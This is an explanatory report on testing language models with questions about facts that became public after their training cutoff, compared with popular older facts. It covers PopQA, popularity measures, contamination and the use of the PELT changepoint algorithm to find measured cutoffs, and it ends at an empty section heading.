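# Testing language models on facts newer than their training data, compared with well-known facts

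## Two kinds of factual question

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, much of it from the web. It can then answer many factual questions without looking anything up, because the answers appeared repeatedly in its training text. The training data contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called the knowledge cutoff, so the model's knowledge stops there too. Since the early 2020s, researchers have built benchmarks (sets of test questions with a rule for scoring them) from facts that became public after the cutoff, and have compared the scores with those for well-known older facts. Interpreting this comparison correctly requires some understanding of how a model learns facts.

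### How training stores a fact

A language model consists of parameters, which in current systems are billions of numbers, and a fixed calculation that uses them to turn an input text into a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. Training compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next in a stretch of text, then shifts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. For example, the model may at first give "Florence" a tiny probability after "Dante was born in". After training on enough passages that link Dante to the city, it gives "Florence" most of the probability. The model then produces "Florence" from its parameters when the input mentions Dante and a birth, without keeping a copy of those passages to look up.

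Researchers write such a fact as a subject, a relation and an answer, as in (Dante, born in, Florence). Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues applied this database format to language models in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They turned each triple into a sentence with a gap at the end and counted the fact as known if the model filled the gap correctly. On a set of general questions, BERT-large, a Google model of the time, had the right word among its ten most likely answers in 57.1% of cases, compared with 63.5% for a system trained to extract such facts from text. The wording of the gapped sentence affected the score, so Petroni and colleagues treated their results as a lower bound on what the models knew. Researchers can also trace an answer back towards its origin. For the question about Dante's birthplace, the method in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*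 (2022) counts the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

Removing facts from the training text can test whether a model's answers come from that text. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models with the same architecture and amount of data. One model in each pair learned from ordinary text, and the other learned from the same text after software had replaced the names of people, places and organisations with numbered placeholders. When asked factual questions without a supporting passage, the models trained on anonymised text had close to random accuracy at every model size. The software had missed 10 to 13% of the names, so these models may still have recalled a few facts.

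A language model's parameters are only partly like a database, where every query about the capital of France reaches the same entry. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, followed 230 facts through the training of an open model with seven billion parameters and tested each in six formats, including open questions, multiple choice and true-or-false statements. They could test 1,031 cases in which the model got a fact right in one format and could handle a second format in general. In 47.9% of these, it got the fact wrong in the second format. A wrong answer therefore does not prove that a model lacks the fact, since the model might have answered correctly with another wording. Models can also lose facts they have stored. The model in *LMEnt* (2025) kept both gaining and losing facts as training proceeded.

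A model's parameters stop changing when training ends, so they cannot reflect later events unless someone trains the model further. Most developers publish a cutoff date, called the declared cutoff, but it can be vague. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data for Claude Haiku 4.5. The company's developer documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists February 2025 as the same model's "reliable knowledge cutoff", which Anthropic defines as the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Researchers can check such dates by finding a measured cutoff, the date at which a model's accuracy on dated questions drops and stays lower.

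### Closed-book and open-book testing

A model must answer a closed-book question without documents or search. The name comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), which proposed the task to measure how much knowledge a model had stored. An open-book question comes with a document or permission to search. Closed-book scores reflect memory, while open-book scores also reflect the ability to find and read a source.

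In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) could separate questions whose answers appear in a model's training text from those whose answers don't, because they used nanochat, a family of small models whose entire training text is public. They searched its 97 million documents for the answers to 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google, and found a document that answered the question in 66.2% of cases. Without any help, a nanochat model of 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered 19.6% of those questions, compared with 0.8% of the questions whose answers they had not found. When they gave the model a passage of about 200 words containing the answer, its accuracy on the first group rose to 46.8%. So in a closed-book test, a model can rarely answer a question when the fact is missing from its training text, and it may still fail when the fact is there.

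Larger models recall far more facts than smaller ones. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) includes 2,104 closed-book questions that have answers in Wikipedia but that five openly available models had failed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of them correctly.

### A birthplace and a football final

OpenAI's documentation, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026 and lists web search as a separate tool, which a tester can leave switched off. The tester could ask the model where Dante was born and who scored the winning goal in the final of the 2026 men's football World Cup. Ferran Torres scored that goal on 19 July 2026, eleven weeks after the cutoff, according to PBS News' *Spain wins the World Cup by beating Argentina 1-0* (2026).

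If a model answers "Florence" to a question about Dante, no further explanation is needed, because it may simply be recalling texts that have linked him to the city for centuries. If it answers "Ferran Torres" to a question about something that happened after its training cutoff, with search switched off, the tester needs an explanation other than recall, as long as the cutoff date is right.

The model may have guessed. With four options, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, which is called the chance level. Guessing succeeds much less often on an open question, but a model whose training text covered Spanish football could still occasionally guess Torres.

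It may also have inferred the answer from older knowledge. How easily it can do this depends on which fact about the match the question is about. FIFA announced the stadium in 2024, so a question about the venue of the final would test nothing new. Spain entered the tournament as European champions, so they were a reasonable guess for the winner. A goal by a substitute in extra time is much harder to predict. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a set of 1,713 questions about events in the news, acknowledges that a model could guess some answers with some probability, but considers the exact answers unpredictable enough. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), which draws its questions from news articles of November 2025, similarly warns that earlier text may have foreshadowed some of the events.

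The remaining possibility is that the tester has the cutoff wrong. The developer may have trained the model further on later text, or the declared date may be inaccurate.

It takes several right answers to distinguish between these explanations. If an informed guess would get each of twenty unrelated open questions right 5% of the time, the probability of guessing ten or more correctly is about one in ninety million. A model with that score has almost certainly seen text from after its supposed cutoff. With four options per question, random guessing gets ten or more out of twenty right about once in seventy attempts, so anyone who tests dozens of models should expect to see such a score by chance.

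Wrong answers can also differ between new and changed facts. The World Cup scorer is a new fact, with no older answer to replace. The holder of the World Cup is a changed fact, because Argentina held it until 19 July 2026 and Spain has held it since. A model that relies on its parameters has an outdated answer to the question of who holds the cup. *FreshLLMs* (2023) uses "fresh knowledge" to cover both types, and this report uses "emerging fact".

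### Popularity and date

The Dante question and the football question both concern famous subjects but differ in date. In many comparisons, the old and new questions also differ in popularity, because questions drawn from the news are often about people and places that few have heard of. Popularity means how much people write or read about an entity, and researchers usually estimate it from Wikipedia page views, as in the benchmark PopQA. It varies independently of date, so a question can be old and popular, old and obscure, new and popular, or new and obscure.

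| | Fact public before the cutoff | Fact public after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Popular entity** | Dante's birthplace (Florence) | Holder of the men's World Cup (Spain, since 19 July 2026) |
| **Obscure entity** | Boiling point of triphosgene, a laboratory reagent (206 °C) | Winner of a village council by-election in September 2026 |

The dates assume GPT-6 Astra's declared cutoff, and the triphosgene question comes from the closed-book set by Cheng and colleagues. The popularity gap is the difference in accuracy between popular facts (upper left cell) and rare facts (lower left cell). The post-cutoff gap is the difference in accuracy between the left and right columns. A tester who compares the Dante question with the by-election question changes both popularity and date, and cannot tell how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the date.

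Comparisons of that sort are easy to build by accident. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, half of the 400 questions ask for a fact specific to one news article, and the other half are general questions on the article's theme, so the two halves differ in how specific the fact is as well as in its date. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for search systems, separates date from popularity by labelling each piece of evidence as fresh or not and then grading the older evidence for popularity. The grader is a language model instructed to rely on its own knowledge and to label anything beyond that knowledge as non-popular. This rule is sensible for older facts, but applied to new ones it could label the most-watched football match of 2026 as non-popular. A test that covers all four combinations of date and popularity therefore needs a measure of popularity from outside the model.

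A question's time-sensitivity is how soon its answer is likely to change. People often confuse it with newness, which depends on whether a given model's training text held the answer. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes of time-sensitivity, from answers likely to change within an hour to answers that never change. The name of the US president changes every few years, the chemical symbol for gold never does, and the leader of the Olympic medal table changes by the hour during the Games but not between them. "Who is the president of the United States?" is time-sensitive, yet GPT-6 Astra can answer it from memory because the current president took office in January 2025. The scorer of the 2026 winning goal will never change, but that fact is new to the same model. "Who was the US president in 1995?", an example from Cheng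 and colleagues, includes a date but is neither time-sensitive nor new.

A question written from a recent source can still be about an older fact. *OKBench* (2025) generates questions from each day's news and has human checkers reject those that someone could have answered earlier, such as a question dated July 2025 about the US population in 2024.

Whether a fact is emerging also depends on the model. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2, so an event in mid-May 2026 is emerging for GPT-6 Astra but not for Fable 5.2. A benchmark that asks both models the same questions will favour Fable because of its later cutoff rather than its skill.

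### Why anyone runs these tests

Some testers want to know what a model has stored. Closed-book questions about facts from before the training cutoff measure how much of the available text the model retained, and questions about later facts show where its knowledge ends. *RealTime QA* (2022), an early benchmark of questions about current news, includes closed-book models for a related purpose, to show how much the questions depend on up-to-date information.

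A larger group wants scores it can trust and worries about contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, distinguish exact contamination, where the training data contains a test item word for word, from syntactic contamination, where it contains a rephrased version. Either can inflate a score, because the model may be repeating an answer instead of working it out. Publishers put benchmarks on the web, where developers gather training text, and many developers keep that text secret, so outsiders cannot check for overlap.

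A model can recall that Dante was born in Florence only if its training text contains that fact, so the fact's presence there doesn't make a test of stored knowledge less valid. It is a problem when the score is supposed to measure something else, such as reasoning, reading or search. Questions on emerging facts avoid this problem because nobody could have written down the answer before the event. The fact itself has to be new, since a web page published yesterday can repeat a question from ten years ago. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) concludes from earlier research that recent publication alone does not establish a clean test set.

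Fair tests of search systems also need questions that the model can't answer from memory, because otherwise a correct reply shows nothing about its searching. Cheng and colleagues found that models can differ widely in recall but score similarly on search. GPT-5 scored 55.8% on their closed-book questions and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%, while on a different set of search questions the two scored 77.7% and 73.2%. They note that a question is certain to require search only when the answer is missing from the training data and present in the search results. But they decided against post-cutoff questions, because cutoffs differ between models and one set could not be new for all of them. Instead, they used obscure entities and questions that chain several facts together, and removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. A model that recalls more facts than Gemini 2.5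 Flash may still be able to answer some of the remaining questions without searching.

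## Why questions about popular entities can be answered from memory

A language model recalls some facts far more reliably than others, mainly because those facts appear more often in its training text. Encyclopaedias, guidebooks and school essays all mention that Dante was born in Florence, while the boiling point of triphosgene appears on far fewer pages. The difference in recall between popular and obscure facts depends on the model, on what the question asks about its subject, and on how the tester measures popularity. Testers therefore need to prepare questions about popular facts nearly as carefully as questions about new ones.

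### Repetition in the training text

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues studied models whose training text is public. They used software to identify the person, place or thing behind each name, then counted, for each question, the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. The count overstates how often the training text states the fact, because only a third of a sample of 300 documents that the researchers read contained enough information to answer the question.

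People given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on questions whose subject and answer appeared together in the fewest training documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether these documents cause a model to answer correctly, by training a model of 4.8 billion parameters twice. Before the second run, they picked 100 questions from each band of document counts and deleted every document that mentioned both the subject and the answer of any of them, which removed about 30% of the training text. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many documents. It did about the same on questions with few, because the first model already got most of those wrong.

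To learn a fact, a model needs training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. A count of documents that mention only the subject also predicts accuracy overall, since famous subjects tend to appear with the answer more often too. But among subject-answer pairs that shared fewer than five documents, that count did not correlate with accuracy. Thousands of training documents may mention a footballer without naming his primary school, so a question about a famous person can still ask for a rare fact.

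*LMEnt* makes the same measurement more cleanly. It trained small models on English Wikipedia alone, after labelling the mentions of each entity, including pronouns and phrases such as "the team". This made it possible to count the passages in which a subject and an answer occurred together, whatever name the passage used for them. Among models of 170 million, 600 million and one billion parameters, the larger ones did better on pairs that shared at least 100 passages, but barely better on pairs that shared fewer. Repetition did not guarantee recall. Between checkpoints, the largest model forgot 5.2% of the facts with more than a thousand shared passages and learned 8% of those with one to ten. Wording may explain part of this, because among the most frequent pairs the model was more likely to be right when more of the passages named both entities in full.

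One theory of why rare facts get lost starts from the number of facts a model has to store. A model represents each fact as a direction in an internal space, and because there are more facts than dimensions, the directions overlap. When the model retrieves one fact, it also picks up interference from others. Repetition strengthens the signal for a fact, and additional parameters make room that reduces the interference. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, turned this into a formula:

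quality = σ(α · log₁₀ P + β · log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, and S is the number of scholarly works on a topic, which stands in for how often the training text covers it. The constants α, β and γ are fitted to the data, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The data came from 16 open models with one billion to 405 billion parameters. Each was asked for ten references on each of 24 topics, and software checked each reference against library catalogues. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality.

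In this theory, quality rises with the logarithms of both a model's parameter count and the amount of literature on a topic, so more of one can make up for less of the other. Within the Llama family, ten times as many parameters went with a rise of about 0.22 in quality. Across all the families, ten times as much literature on a topic went with a rise of about 0.08. A model would therefore need a little over twice as many parameters to do as well on a topic with a tenth of the literature. But the models chose which references to give, and probably gave the best-known ones on each topic, so the experiment is better evidence about rare topics than about rare facts. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that their data fit the theory but don't rule out others.

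### PopQA

Outsiders cannot count pairs in training text that a developer keeps secret. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) looked for a feature of the question itself that would indicate when a system should rely on its memory and when it should look things up. Most questions in existing sets concerned popular subjects, so the researchers built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions covering the whole range of popularity.

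The questions are based on subject-relation-answer triples from Wikidata, a public database. The triples cover 16 relations: occupation, place of birth, genre, father, mother, country, producer, director, screenwriter, composer, author, colour, religion, sport, capital, and "capital of". Each relation has one template, such as "Who was the director of [subject]?", which is filled in with the subject's name. Any answer that Wikidata lists for that subject and relation counts as correct. Each subject's popularity is measured by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page.

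A random draw from Wikidata would consist almost entirely of obscure subjects. Mallen and colleagues therefore counted how often each subject's name appeared in an 800-megabyte sample of web text. If f is that count and R is a random number between 0 and 1, they kept a triple only when f > exp(8R − 6), up to 2,000 triples per relation. If f is a plain count, this rule always keeps subjects that appear eight times or more, keeps three in four of those that appear once, and drops those that never appear. PopQA's least popular subjects are therefore obscure but still mentioned on the web.

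Ten models answered the questions, ranging from one with 1.3 billion parameters to two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. A reply counted as correct if it contained an accepted answer. GPT-3 got 35% right, and GPT-Neo, an open model with 20 billion parameters, got 25%. The correlation between the logarithm of a subject's page views and whether the model answered correctly was roughly 0.4 for GPT-3's davinci-003 version, the strongest model, and 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo. The small model's correlation was probably weak because it knew little about popular subjects either.

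On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, GPT-Neo models of 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and davinci-003 scored 19%. On subjects with more than 10,000 monthly views, accuracy clearly rose with model size. Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models mostly recall more popular facts, and predicted that models of any practical size would still recall few rare ones.

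### Relations a model can guess

Some of those 15 to 19% are probably guesses. Asked the PopQA question "In what country is Pierre?", which refers to the capital of South Dakota, davinci-003 answered France. Guessing from the language of a town's name gives the wrong country for Pierre but the right one for most towns. Questions about colour have few possible answers, and models often give the most common one, such as red. Mallen and colleagues found that models scored well on country and sport questions whether or not the subject was popular. Scores on author, director and occupation questions were lower and, for the larger models, rose steeply with popularity, as one would expect if the models were recalling facts.

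EntityQuestions, a 2021 dataset that also draws its triples from Wikidata, has a similar flaw. Many of its questions about capitals concern obscure subjects whose names contain the answer, such as the "canton of Marseille-Belsunce", whose capital is Marseille. Accuracy on the capital questions is therefore high for the least popular subjects, lower for moderately popular ones and higher again for the most popular.

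Guessing makes the gap in memory between popular and rare facts look smaller than it is. Suppose a model remembers 80% of the popular facts in a test and 10% of the rare ones, a gap of 70 points. Suppose also that half the questions in each group are guessable, and that when the model doesn't remember the answer to a guessable question, it guesses correctly 60% of the time. It then scores 86% on the popular questions and 37% on the rare ones, a gap of 49 points. If instead every rare question is guessable and no popular one is, the scores are 80% and 64%, a gap of 16 points, although the model remembers the same facts.

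### Measuring popularity

Page views are free and cover every Wikipedia subject, but they measure how much people read about a subject, while a model learns from what people write. EntityQuestions instead counted the links to a subject's Wikipedia page. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) used the number of statements about the subject in Wikidata, which depends on how much editors have entered. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined seven such counts, including page views, links and statements, with weights chosen from the answers of 34 models. It also included the difficulty of the relation, since people write more about an album's artist than about its record label. The resulting estimate of difficulty had a correlation of only −0.40 with how well models scored on new questions.

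Counts from the training text predict accuracy better than page views do. *LMEnt* compared five measures on PopQA: page views of the subject, page views of the answer, passages that mention the subject, passages that mention the answer, and passages that mention both. The number of passages that mention both correlated best with accuracy, including for models trained on broader data than Wikipedia.

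Entities with more page views tend to appear more often in training text, but this relationship is weak for rare entities. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of people, places, organisations, artworks and products in all 7.4 trillion tokens of the OLMo models' public training data and compared the counts with page views. Across 2,000 entities, the average rank correlation was 0.76, where 1 means both measures put the entities in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The correlation was only 0.10 among the rarest entities, and practically zero for rare people and places.

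The figure of 0.76 is partly a result of the design. For each type of entity, Mozafari and colleagues sampled 5,000 and kept the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest, so the comparison leaves out the entities in between. Page views are evidently useful for distinguishing a famous city from an obscure village, but hardly for ranking two obscure villages. The larger OLMo model ranked the rare entities somewhat better (0.31) when asked which of two was more popular. However, using the tested model's own judgement to choose rare questions would be circular, because the choice would depend partly on what the model knows.

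If a model's training data is secret, a tester could count pairs in a public collection instead. Kandpal and colleagues counted pairs for the same trivia questions in five collections, and the counts had rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. Most of those questions had between a hundred and 100,000 documents, so the agreement may be weaker for facts that appear only a few times.

### Rare facts and larger models

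The prediction that larger models would do little better on rare facts was open to doubt when it appeared. Kandpal and colleagues found in the same year that each tenfold increase in BLOOM's parameters added about the same number of points to its accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. PopQA's scores of 15%, 16% and 19% roughly fit such a slow, steady gain over a short range of model sizes. Kandpal and colleagues were also pessimistic about scale, because extending their trend to human accuracy required a model with more than 10¹⁸ parameters.

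Later results show larger gains. *LUMOS* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions about entities that occur only once in the training text. A model with 7 billion parameters got 53.6% right and one with 32 billion got 68.2%, where chance is 25%. Names may give away some answers, but both models get the same clues. A classifier that read the smaller model's internal activations did relatively better than the model's own answers. The researchers take this as evidence that the model had stored many of the facts but failed to retrieve them.

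Open questions show a similar pattern. Giordano and Razniewski asked 20 models to list everything they knew about randomly chosen Wikipedia subjects, most of them obscure. They measured precision, the share of a model's statements that their reference texts supported, and recall, the share of the reference facts that the model stated. Among the ten models with published sizes, a score combining precision and recall had a correlation of 0.81 with the logarithm of the parameter count. However, Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, scored below a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) describes a method of estimating a model's undisclosed size from how many obscure facts it knows.

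Gemini 3 Pro's success on the closed-book questions by Cheng and colleagues, which five open models had failed, supports the same conclusion. Size cannot explain all of the gain, because the developers of such models also changed the training data and methods. Still, the gain makes the forecast from BLOOM look like a poor guide to later systems.

Models still do better on popular subjects. In a separate experiment, Giordano and Razniewski sampled 200 subjects from each of three bands, based on number of Wikidata statements (under 20, 20 to 49, and 50 or more). GPT-5.4's recall was 24% in the lowest band, 29% in the middle and 39% in the highest. DeepSeek V3.2, an open Chinese model, went from 26% to 28% and 36%. Llama 4 Scout stayed between 6% and 8%, too low for popularity to make much difference.

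The size of GPT-5.4's gap is uncertain. The researchers prompted models to expect 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and perhaps five or ten for less popular ones, which encouraged longer lists for the popular subjects. In another experiment, raising these numbers increased GPT-5.4's recall from 21% to 27%. Subjects in the lowest popularity band were also not very obscure, because the researchers had excluded those with short Wikipedia articles or fewer than ten statements.

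Larger models also make a different kind of mistake. A large model may correctly describe an obscure painter but get the birthplace wrong. Robertson and colleagues asked 25 models for a short description of an entity and three specific facts about it. Among models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, 55% of attempted answers did not fit the entity at all, compared with 12% among larger commercial models. When the models described the right entity, the share of wrong facts fell less, from about half to a little over a quarter. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, likewise conclude that scale has improved average performance while failures on infrequent knowledge persist.

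The 2022 claim therefore holds for small models like those in *LMEnt* but not in general. Larger models do better on rare facts, though each further gain requires multiplying the model's size. Tests cannot use rare facts in place of facts the model has never seen, because a stronger model may well know the rare ones.

### Building the set of popular facts

The popular questions should be chosen to match the relations in the emerging facts, in the same proportions and with the same templates. If recent events yield questions about winners, office-holders and film directors, the popular questions should ask about those from earlier years. Otherwise a difference between the two sets may only reflect that directors are harder to recall than countries.

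The tester can then draw triples from Wikidata, keeping every accepted answer, along with the subject's identifier to match page views to the right person when two share a name. Each fact should have been public well before the cutoff and unchanged since. Giordano and Razniewski classified 100 of their entities and judged that knowledge about 25 of them, mostly living public figures, was likely to change, so this check will remove a fair number of candidates.

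Testers need to remove guessable relations, such as country, sport and colour, before sampling questions. For any other relation, they can work out how often the most common answer would be right, and drop the relation if that score is high. A trial run also helps, because high accuracy that doesn't vary with popularity suggests guessing. Testers should also remove individual questions whose subject's name contains the answer, and apply the same rules to the emerging facts.

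Next, the tester sorts the remaining subjects into bands by the logarithm of their page views, for example under 100 a month, 100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, and above. The tester should count only views up to the model's cutoff, because a place such as Greenland can become much more popular afterwards. Mozafari and colleagues stopped counting in December 2024, where the OLMo training text ends. Page views hardly rank the rarest subjects, so the tester should leave these in one band or sort them by how often subject and answer occur together in a public text collection.

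The popular facts come from the top band, and the rare facts needed to measure the popularity gap come from the lower ones. Each band should have the same number of questions for each relation. With 200 questions per band, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points, and the difference between two bands has a margin of about ten. A tester who expects a smaller gap needs more questions.

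## Finding the date at which a model's knowledge ends

A comparison of old and new facts needs a date to divide them, and an error in either direction makes the post-cutoff gap look smaller. If the date is too early, some of the supposedly new facts were in the training text, and the model can answer from memory. If it is too late, some of the supposedly old facts were missing from that text, and the model gets them wrong. The obvious choice is the declared cutoff, and researchers who checked such dates against models' answers found some a few months too early and others more than two years too late.

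### What developers declare

Developers first train a model on a large collection of text from the web and elsewhere, in a long stage called pretraining. In the shorter stages that follow, the model learns from sample conversations and from people's ratings of its replies. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that a declared cutoff may cover only pretraining, so the later stages can add a little newer information. Developers publish the cutoff to tell users when answers become unreliable, and do not promise that the model has seen nothing later.

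Developers also publish different kinds of date. In *FinCutBench*, a benchmark of financial facts, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared the published dates for ten models. Anthropic's dates for Claude Haiku 4.5's reliable knowledge and its training data are five months apart. Google gives March 2026 for Gemini 3.8 Flash but adds that its knowledge of some subjects stops in January 2025. The researchers found no date for four models in Alibaba's Qwen family. According to OpenAI's summary of the training data for GPT-6 Astra, some material may have been collected as late as 6 August 2026, more than three months after the declared cutoff.

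### Asking the model

A model's statement about its own cutoff is a prediction like any other output, and it can be far off. *LLMLagBench* reports that xAI's Grok-4, when asked, gave a date in late 2023, about a year before its declared cutoff of November 2024. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, almost three years before its declared cutoff.

In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell which individual facts they know. They collected 2,226 dated facts about US economic statistics, share prices and interest-rate decisions, and asked multiple-choice questions about each. In one version, every possible value appeared twice, once with the words "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value". GPT-5 chose an "I know this value" option for 38% of the facts. When the options did not include these statements,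 it picked the right value for 76% of the facts, compared with about 27% expected by chance. Among the facts it had marked as unknown, it got 75% right for the period before its measured cutoff and 33% right for the period after. A set of new facts built from those GPT-5 marked as unknown would therefore include many that it did know.

Models can also overstate their knowledge. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on these facts fell to chance after mid-2021, but the model kept choosing "I know" options until early 2023. Its declared cutoff is December 2023.

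### Old text in new collections

Part of the mismatch comes from the training text. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) showed in *Dated Data* that a model can have different cutoffs for different sources. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each successive token of a text. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023, and called the month whose versions had the lowest perplexity the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

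Three models trained on the Pile, a public text collection, had their lowest perplexity around March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. RedPajama, an open model whose training text included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, had its lowest perplexity in 2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in its training text were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, a web archive in which even recent collections contain a lot of old text. Deduplication software had missed copies that differed only slightly, so the older versions outnumbered the newest one.

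This matters most for changed facts, because the training text may contain the new answer but repeat the old one far more often. Measuring perplexity works only if the tester can see the model's probabilities, which rules out many commercial models. *Dated Data* covered models that are now old, but *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) repeated the perplexity measurement on five more. It also asked four open models about 18 recurring facts, each worded three ways, and their answers did not consistently match a single year.

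### A series of questions from the news

*LLMLagBench* needs only a model's answers, so it also works on commercial models. The researchers sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped each day's items by topic. On average, ten outlets had reported each selected story. The language model DeepSeek-V3 then wrote about 8,400 candidate questions from the articles. The researchers checked every candidate by hand and kept 1,713, or about seven a week. They rejected questions that a model could answer without the news, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

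Each model receives the questions one at a time, with an instruction to write "I don't know" if it does not know the answer. DeepSeek-V3 compares the reply with the reference answer and scores it 0 for no agreement, 1 for partial agreement and 2 for full agreement. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human raters (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

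Some scores still don't reflect what a model knows. One question about a tennis semi-final, for instance, has only two possible answers, so a model can easily guess the right one. Guesses and grading errors gave a Polish model full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff. A method for finding the cutoff therefore has to look for a lasting change in the average score instead of relying on single scores.

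### How PELT finds a change

*LLMLagBench* finds such changes with an algorithm called PELT, for "pruned exact linear time", which Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley (2011) introduced in *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost*. The algorithm divides a series into segments. Each segment has a cost, which is low when its values are alike, and each changepoint (a boundary between segments) adds a fixed penalty β:

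total cost = sum of segment costs + β × number of changepoints

The algorithm adds a changepoint only when doing so improves the fit to the data by more than the penalty, β. Without the penalty, the best-fitting division would put every value in its own segment.

Suppose a model's monthly accuracy over ten months is 70, 72, 69, 71, 70, 52, 31, 30, 29 and 31%. A common measure of how poorly a segment fits is the sum of squared differences from the segment's average. The table shows the best way to divide the ten months into segments for each number of changepoints.

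| Changepoints | Segments (months) | Squared error | Total cost if β = 100 | Total cost if β = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–10 | 3,590.5 | 3,590.5 | 3,590.5 |
| 1 | 1–6, 7–10 | 290.1 | 390.1 | 790.1 |
| 2 | 1–5, 6, 7–10 | 8.0 | 208.0 | 1,008.0 |
| 3 | 1–2, 3–5, 6, 7–10 | 6.8 | 306.8 | 1,506.8 |

A penalty of 100 gives two changepoints and a penalty of 500 gives one, so the number of cutoffs a tester reports depends partly on the penalty.

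Ten months allow 512 divisions, and 1,713 questions allow far too many to try. PELT instead works through the series from the start, using the cheapest cost of each shorter stretch to find that of the next:

F(s) = the smallest value of F(t) + C(t+1 … s) + β, over all t before s

Here F(s) is the lowest total cost for the first s values, t is the position of the last changepoint, and C is the cost of the segment after it. F(0) is set to −β so that the first segment carries no penalty. To save time, the pruning step discards any t for which F(t) + C(t+1 … s) is at least F(s). This doesn't change the result, because such a t can never again be the best place for the last changepoint, provided that splitting a segment never raises its cost, as with squared error. In the example with β = 100, by month 6 the algorithm can discard every division whose first segment extends past month 6.

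PELT detects sudden steps, so a gradual decline can appear as two changepoints close together. This is why month 6 in the example becomes its own segment.

### What the news questions found

| Model | Declared cutoff | Changepoints in *LLMLagBench* | Average score in each segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | about 1.7 until the first drop |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25, 0.93, 0.05 |
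| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | 0.72, 0.19 |

Grok-4's two changepoints are six weeks apart and match its declared date, so they probably mark one decline.

Claude Sonnet 4's changepoints are almost two years apart. The researchers suggest that its pretraining ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic then added a smaller amount of newer text. But at least a dozen models from nine developers, including Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, also have a changepoint in February 2023, which makes this explanation doubtful. The questions about later events may be harder, or the developers may have used similar web collections. Grok-4's scores don't drop at that point, so a strong enough model could learn the answers.

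Comparing the dates at which different models start to fail can help tell these explanations apart. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) asked models to estimate the probability of events and measured their error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (lower is better). GPT-5.1's error jumped by about 0.13 in September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 in January 2025, each at the model's own cutoff. Human forecasters did almost equally well on questions from before and after the cutoffs. Performance that worsens at a model's own cutoff is good evidence of missing knowledge, but if many models get worse in the same month, the questions may be the cause.

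GPT-OSS-120B's score dropped ten months before its declared cutoff. It still averages 0.24 on the *LLMLagBench* leaderboard for events of 2024 and 0.11 for those of 2025, so its knowledge did not stop completely. The training text probably contained some material from 2024, but too little for the model to learn most of the facts. Claude Opus 4.5 shows a similar mismatch. The leaderboard lists its declared cutoff as August 2025, but its monthly average fell from 1.50 in December 2024 to 0.21 in March 2025.

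### Refusals that look like missing knowledge

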